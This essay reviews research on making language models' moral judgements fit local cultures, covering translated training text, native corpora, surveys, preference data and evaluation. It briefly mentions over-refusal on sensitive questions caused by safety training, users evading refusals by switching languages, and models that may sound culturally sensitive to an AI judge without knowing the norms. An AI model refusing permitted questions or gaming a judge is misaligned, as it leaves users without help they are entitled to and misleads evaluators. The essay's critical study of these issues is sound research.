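*MET* (Lee, Kwon et al., 2026), a study of moral reasoning in six languages, argues that sound moral judgement depends on local values, so models should take account of their users' cultures. The best argument for this is that users live with the consequences of the advice. Someone in Seoul who asks whether to contradict a parent will have to deal with a Korean family's reaction. Legitimacy is also a concern, because nobody in Seoul chose a Californian company to decide what children owe their parents.

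UNESCO's member states started from common values in their 2021 *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, which makes human rights the basis for AI in every country. The case for common values is strongest where local opinion tolerates serious harm, such as domestic violence. Common rules also stop people from getting around a model's refusal by switching languages. But if the people who write the rules work in English, they may mistake an English norm for a universal one.

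A third position is that models should know local norms without adopting them. Much research on "cultural awareness" implicitly takes this view, including Cohere Labs' *The Culture Funnel* (2026), which calls for models that understand the norms and expectations behind what people write. Such a model could tell a tourist that Egyptians discourage couples from holding hands in public, without disapproving of it. This suits foreigners and dissenters, who need to know the rules but may not agree with them. But a user who asks "Was I wrong to leave?" wants a judgement, and a model can't give one without relying on some values. Knowing the norms also doesn't help users if the model withholds that knowledge, which Zahraei and colleagues suspect happens when safety training makes models refuse sensitive questions.

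The main objection to tying values to a language is that doing so stereotypes its speakers. For *Aligning Cultural Behaviors in Arabic Language Models via Preferences*, Liang, Orel and colleagues (2026) collected norms from all 22 countries of the Arab League. The norms on alcohol range from strict prohibition in Saudi Arabia and Libya, to drinking only in certain venues in Jordan, to fairly liberal customs in Lebanon. A model that inferred one set of "Arab values" from the Arabic script would be wrong about several of these countries.

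People within a country disagree too. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) surveyed nationally representative samples in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India and found a wide spread of preferences in all five. The 21 models it tested mostly gave answers that reflected secular values and self-expression, but some gave more traditional answers in Hindi. This shift stereotypes a secular Indian who writes in Hindi, though it might look like progress to a developer who wants models to reflect each community.

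Some researchers therefore want models to reflect the values of several groups at once, an approach called pluralistic alignment. Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Surveys to Narratives*, point out that most cultural adaptation aims at a culture's average instead.

A developer can take different approaches to different subjects. The same rules can apply across cultures for severe harms, while knowledge of local norms is enough for most questions of etiquette. On contested matters such as divorce, a model can describe the range of local views and ask about the user's own. The developer should choose the approach for each subject before testing, because a position of 0 on the echo measure is the target only where the model is supposed to give native speakers' judgements.

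### Removing, labelling and mixing translated text

The most obvious remedy is to delete translated text before pretraining. Suppose that half of a corpus of 1 billion tokens is translated, and that a detector catches 80% of the translated text and wrongly flags 10% of the native text. Deleting everything it flags leaves 450 million native tokens and 100 million translated ones. The translated share falls from 50% to 18%, but the corpus shrinks by 45%.

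Nobody seems to have published an experiment that removes translations from a real corpus and measures the effect on a model's moral judgements. The evidence for removing them is indirect, such as Velasco and Roque's finding that models trained on native Indonesian recognized toxic language better. Removal fails if the model gets worse at subjects that only translations covered, such as chemistry, or if its moral answers don't change because English text or post-training supplies the same ideas.

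Developers could label translated text instead of deleting it. Each document would start with a short tag, such as "translated from English" or "written in Indonesian", so that the model could learn what tends to follow each one. The developer would then put the tag for native text before users' questions. Running a classifier over the corpus is a much smaller burden than losing half of it, and mislabelling a document does less damage than deleting it by mistake.

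The evidence for labels comes from a related use, tagging cultural content. Cohere Labs had a model tag 5.6 million training examples for signs of culture, such as places and social norms, and found that such content makes up less of the data in post-training than in pretraining, while mathematics and code make up more. It then fine-tuned a small model with the tags included, which raised scores by 8% on NormAd, a test of social norms, and by 2.3% on a multilingual knowledge test. Adding more cultural examples without tags helped less and damaged general ability. These tags described what a text was about, so it is still a guess that tags for translated origin would work as well. A developer could test this by asking a model trained with them the same moral questions with the native tag, the translated tag and no tag. If the answers don't change, the tags aren't affecting them.

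Mixing in more native text has better support. Several studies found that training on native text after translated text closed part of the gap with models trained only on native text. In *DAKULTUR* (Müller-Eberstein, Zhang and van der Goot, 2025), 63 Danish speakers wrote questions that required knowledge of Danish culture and accepted or rejected 1,038 answers from three models. All three were versions of Llama 2 trained on machine-translated Danish examples to follow instructions. Only one, SnakModel, had first continued pretraining on Danish text.

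| Model | Sentiment test | Danish proverbs | Citizenship tests | Answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, translated instructions | 62.9 | 49.1 | 58.5 | 13.9% |
| Chat model, translated instructions | 65.9 | 57.3 | 55.6 | 15.0% |
| Danish text, then translated instructions (SnakModel) | 66.7 | 71.1 | 71.9 | 42.4% |

The translated instructions were enough to make the models answer in Danish. Participants rejected answers because the content was wrong or incomplete, and almost never for the language. The sentiment scores hardly differ between the models, so a developer who relied on that test would have missed most of the benefit of the Danish text. The Danish text helped most with food and traditions, where SnakModel's acceptance rate was more than ten times as high as the other models', and it helped more with lifestyle and social norms than with trivia, geography and politics.

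Even so, Danes rejected more than half of SnakModel's answers. The study had no comparison model given the same amount of extra training on translated Danish, so some of the gain could come from seeing more Danish of any kind. It also gives little evidence on ethics, because the participants avoided moral and political subjects even though they were anonymous.

Mixing in native text mainly requires computing time and the text itself. A model can also lose abilities it had in English, so developers usually keep some English in the training data, which means cross-lingual transfer continues.

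### Collecting new native text

Web archives already contain some native text under the wrong language label. Data Science for Social Impact, a lab at the University of Pretoria, describes in *AfirkaLLM Part 1* (2026) how it gathered text for 40 African languages. The lab helped build a language-identification test from 373,230 lines of web text that speakers had labelled. The largest general-purpose AI models scored about 24 points out of 100 lower than tools built for language identification. A developer who uses the wrong tool may conclude that a language has almost no text when the crawler has labelled its pages as Arabic or English.

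The lab also tried to get more pages into the archive. 85 contributors in 19 countries chose 700 web addresses in 34 languages as starting points for Common Crawl's crawler. The lab credits this campaign with 343,000 additional pages in African languages, and the number of pages in Setswana nearly quadrupled in one crawl. From a shortlist of 892,000 candidate pages, the lab kept only the 109,062 (about one in eight) whose language two detectors agreed on.

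Together with existing collections, this produced 18.6 billion tokens in 256 languages. Afrikaans and Swahili account for about half of the tokens, while 173 languages have fewer than a million each. No filter or sampling method will produce enough text to pretrain a model in those 173 languages, so people would have to write, record or digitize more.

The lab does not report screening the collection for translations. It drew on FineWeb2, HPLT and Wikipedia, which all contain translated pages, so "African text" here means any text in an African language, including translations. A seeding campaign could raise the translated share if contributors mostly suggest the sites of churches, aid agencies and foreign broadcasters. Asking contributors who writes each site, and in which language, would take only a few minutes per site.

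Communities may also object to how developers use their text. In 2026, the Coalition on Digital Impact (CODI) published a framework for deciding what data a language needs. CODI's *A New Framework to Help Every Language Thrive in AI* sums up one finding as "translation is not representation" and adds that technical readiness must go together with cultural representation and community control of the data. Earlier, in the spring, Vergnolle (2026) forwarded a draft in *MVD Progression Roadmap* in which a community first picks one of three goals: making its language searchable, building tools such as speech recognition, or training generative AI. The community then compares the data, consent arrangements and cultural quality it has with what that goal requires. Vergnolle suggested assessing the existing data before picking a goal, which seems wiser because a community with 200 digitized pages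 can then rule out training generative AI at once.

The framework is a planning tool, and CODI has not yet tested whether models built with it match speakers' judgements better. It does address a problem that web crawling does not, since a community that controls its text can say which stories are fit for a chatbot to repeat.

### Training on surveys, stories and moral reasoning

Surveys are an easy source of data on values because the answers already exist. Adilazuarda and colleagues fine-tuned models on the World Values Survey, which asks questions such as how important family is in the respondent's life. They trained a separate adapter, a small set of extra parameters, for each of ten cultures, including Korean, Turkish and Arab. They then used each adapter to classify texts from all ten cultures as offensive or not.

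If an adapter has learned something specific to Korea, it should do better than the others on Korean texts. The team's measure compares each culture's own adapter with the best one for that culture:

distinctiveness = (1/*n*) Σ (own adapter's score / best adapter's score)

Suppose the Korean adapter scores 0.60 on Korean texts and the Turkish adapter scores 0.80 on the same texts. Korea's ratio is 0.60/0.80, or 0.75. If the Turkish adapter is also the best on Turkish texts, Turkey's ratio is 1 and the average of the two ratios is 0.875. The team then added Wikipedia articles about each culture, or stories from NormAd that show norms in everyday situations.

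| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey only | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Survey and Wikipedia | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Survey and NormAd | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| All three | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.86 |

According to the abstract, these narratives consistently make the adapters more distinctive than survey data alone. The table supports this only for NormAd. Combining both kinds of narrative with the survey made the Gemma and Qwen adapters less distinctive than using the survey alone. NormAd also raised Llama's average score on offensive texts from 29.6 to 40.9, but changed the other two models' scores by less than a point.

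The training takes little computing power but can damage the model's other abilities. Llama's score on a test of factual knowledge fell from 45.4 to 42.8 after training on the survey, and training on NormAd alone lowered it to 19.6, probably because the model stopped following instructions. Running a factual test before and after training would catch this. If adapters for other countries do just as well on Korean texts as the Korean one, the training has taught the model how to do the task but nothing about Korea.

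Liu, Korhonen and Gurevych (2025), in *Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models*, used invented conversations instead of survey answers. A large Llama model played both characters in scenes adapted to a culture, such as a meeting in a Suzhou teahouse instead of a London bar. Smaller models then trained on the conversations and on notes about what each speaker intended. To test them, the team had each model answer 44 survey questions as 1,000 different people from each of five countries. They measured the mismatch with real answers by KL divergence:

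mismatch = Σ *P*(*k*) log (*P*(*k*) / *Q*(*k*))

Here *P*(*k*) is the share of the model's answers that chose option *k*, and *Q*(*k*) is the share of people's answers that did. Identical distributions give a mismatch of 0. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average mismatch fell from 0.60 to 0.51, and the share of individual answers it predicted correctly rose from 32% to 40%. Training on conversations about mathematics produced only about a fifth of the reduction in mismatch, so the social content mattered. Qwen2.5 7B did not improve in English, but it improved slightly when the team translated the questions.

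All the conversations were synthetic and in English, so the Suzhou teahouse scene reflects whatever the large model had learned about Chinese manners, possibly from English travel writing. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the data may include stereotypes and caricatures. Chinese readers could look for these in a sample of the conversations, which would take far less work than writing new ones.

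Lee and colleagues trained models to reason about moral dilemmas. Their prompting method, MET, has a model choose the most relevant of 37 moral ideas, such as duties to relatives or the balance of harm and benefit, and apply them in the user's language. Prompting alone helped one of three small models slightly on the team's own test, left another almost unchanged and made the third worse. The team then trained each model on its own answers that had reached the right decision. This raised the average F1 score by 3.7 points, and one model's score in Malay by 12.9 points.

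Each question describes a character and asks what that character would decide, so the correct answers come from the descriptions, not from Malay speakers. In one, the character considers whether a fire chief in Oregon should be punished for taking wood from felled trees for personal use. The character values both strict ethics in public service and forgiveness for honest mistakes, so the correct answer is "ambiguous". Native speakers checked that the adapted stories made sense in their culture, but the description still determined the answer. The test measures whether a model can apply stated values, which is useful for a model that is supposed to understand norms without adopting them. It can't show whether the model knows what most Malay speakers would decide.

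Another result suggests that the training mainly improved language ability. Training on Korean examples raised Hindi scores by 2.1 points, and Hindi examples did the same for Korean, which has a similar word order. Chinese examples raised Korean scores by only 0.8 points, and Korean examples lowered Chinese scores, although the team treats both cultures as Confucian. If the models had mainly learned cultural values, training on either Chinese or Korean should have improved scores in the other language more.

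### Gathering preferences from native speakers

Preference training can correct an answer that is fluent but wrong for Indonesia, as long as Indonesians choose between the answers. Who writes the prompts also matters. For *IndoPref* (2025), fluent Indonesian speakers wrote the prompts and compared the answers, whereas for an earlier multilingual collection, people checked prompts translated from English. IndoPref mainly measures how natural and good an answer is, so it provides less information about moral norms.

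Liang and colleagues built ArabPref, a much larger set for Arabic, with 31,060 training pairs. Each pair contrasts a behaviour that people in a country prefer with one they discourage. Gemini generated the pairs from English sources, including travel blogs, embassies' advice to travellers and an existing collection of cultural descriptions. The pairs were then translated into Arabic. When native speakers reviewed the English candidates, they rejected 15%. The paper describes such checks only for the test data. If the training pairs contain errors at the same rate, about 4,700 of them are wrong.

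The results depend on the test used. After the Arabic model Jais was trained on ArabPref, GPT-4o's average score for the cultural appropriateness of its Arabic answers rose from 3.40 to 4.24 out of 5. But its accuracy on Arabic multiple-choice questions about which behaviour fits which country rose only from 39.4% to 40.2%, which is within sampling error. The model may have learned how a culturally sensitive answer sounds without learning many more norms, a possibility that a developer using only GPT-4o's scores would have missed.

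*CARE* (2025), a smaller collection of people's preferences in Arabic, Chinese and Japanese, raised Jais's accuracy on the same Arabic questions by 6.2 points. This is some evidence that human judgements help more than a larger volume of generated pairs. But CARE did not improve Qwen's accuracy in Arabic, and combining the two datasets raised Qwen's accuracy by 5.3 points in English and only 1.1 in Arabic.

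Human preferences are expensive to collect. If three people each judge 10,000 comparisons at three minutes per comparison, the work takes 1,500 hours. Keeping only the majority's choice to save money discards the disagreement needed to train a pluralistic model. Developers should store each person's choice along with their country, age and region, if the person consents.

### A language with too little native text

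Suppose a developer wants to build an assistant for health and family questions in a language with 300 million tokens of usable text. Of these, 90 million are native, 90 million are translated scripture, and 120 million are translated from English. The text translated from English includes 40 million tokens of advice and opinion, and the rest is mostly science, health and reference text. The developer plans to continue pretraining an open model trained mainly on English.

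Deleting every translation would leave 90 million tokens. Princeton University's African-language project *Lugha-Llama* repeated text in rare languages up to four times, which earlier research had found to cause no discernible harm. Four passes over the remaining text would give 360 million training tokens but add no new subjects. In *AfriqueLLM*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) attribute the limited gains from continued pretraining in African languages, in areas such as mathematics, partly to gaps in the subjects the corpora cover.

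Translations can fill gaps in a language's training data. *Lugha-Llama* (2025) reports that 200 million tokens of educational text translated into Swahili worked better than existing high-quality Swahili corpora. Tests translated from English would exaggerate this advantage, but factual material, such as an explanation of how vaccines work, is still useful in any language.

The developer should therefore remove translations by subject. English judgements about family life are much more likely to appear in the 40 million tokens of advice and opinion than in articles about vaccines, so the advice and opinion should be removed first. Health articles need checking, because those on contraception or mental illness often contain moral advice. Scripture can stay in smaller amounts, so that its style doesn't dominate. Four passes over the native text and one pass over both the 80 million tokens of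 factual translations and 30 million tokens of scripture give a mix of 470 million tokens. Translations make up 23% of this mix, compared with 70% of the original corpus, and all of them are labelled.

Before committing to this plan, the developer can train three copies of the model on 360 million tokens each, with the same amount of English added to prevent forgetting. Native speakers would write the test questions. These results are invented:

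| Training text | Health questions answered correctly | Position on family questions (0 = native speakers, 1 = English speakers) |
|---|---|---|
| Native text only, four passes | 48% | 0.30 |
| All text, as crawled | 57% | 0.55 |
| Selected and labelled mix | 56% | 0.35 |

Here the selected mix is the best choice. It keeps nearly all the health knowledge that translations add and is almost as close to native speakers as the model trained only on native text. If all three models had a position near 0.55, the English judgements would more likely come from the original model or the added English text than from the translations, and the developer should spend the remaining money on native speakers' preferences instead of further filtering.

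Even with the best mix, the position is 0.35, so preference training is still necessary. The 1,500 hours of comparisons should focus on family questions where the model and native speakers disagree. A seeding campaign could run at the same time so the next version needs fewer translations.

### Who should decide that a model is culturally grounded?

A developer who calls a model culturally grounded should name the people and subjects this applies to. "Grounded in Arabic" is too vague to test, while "gives Jordanians' judgements on family matters" can be checked. The claim would be reasonable if the model passed these tests:

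1. On questions that Jordanians wrote, its answers are closer to a representative sample of Jordanians than to English speakers, after correction for guessing.
2. Its answers cover the range of views in the sample, and change when users say that they hold a minority view.
3. Jordanians accept most of its longer answers, including those on moral subjects, and explain why they reject the others.
4. It still meets common standards on severe harm, whatever the survey shows.
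5. It passes again after each update, because later post-training can undo earlier gains.

Natural wording is worth testing separately, since raters may prefer an answer for its style. *A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish Translation* (2026) measures whether models prefer a machine translation or a person's more idiomatic version. Wu and Piper asked people in 14 languages which of two morals best fitted a story. They first translated every moral through another language so that none had the advantage of native wording.

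AI judges can help evaluate large numbers of responses. In *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026), an AI judge and native speakers of English, Korean and Chinese picked the same winner in 88% to 93% of comparisons where neither called a tie. But there was only one speaker per language, and they were judging helpfulness. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) warns that a model aligned to one group's preferences may be unfit to judge another's. An AI judge with English speakers' values would approve of responses that repeat those values in another language, so native speakers of that language should make the final judgement on moral questions.

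Which speakers do this matters as much as how many take part. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues advertised mainly at universities and had hardly anyone under 20 or over 70. Liang and colleagues did better on residence, with 95% of their annotators living in their native countries, but they had only two or three per country. Two or three people may be enough to catch a mistake about table manners in Egypt, but not to show what more than 100 million Egyptians think about divorce. A local university or survey institute could recruit a representative sample, and community organizations could help choose the questions. The developer should provide access to the model and pay for the work, but should not choose the raters or decide which results to publish.
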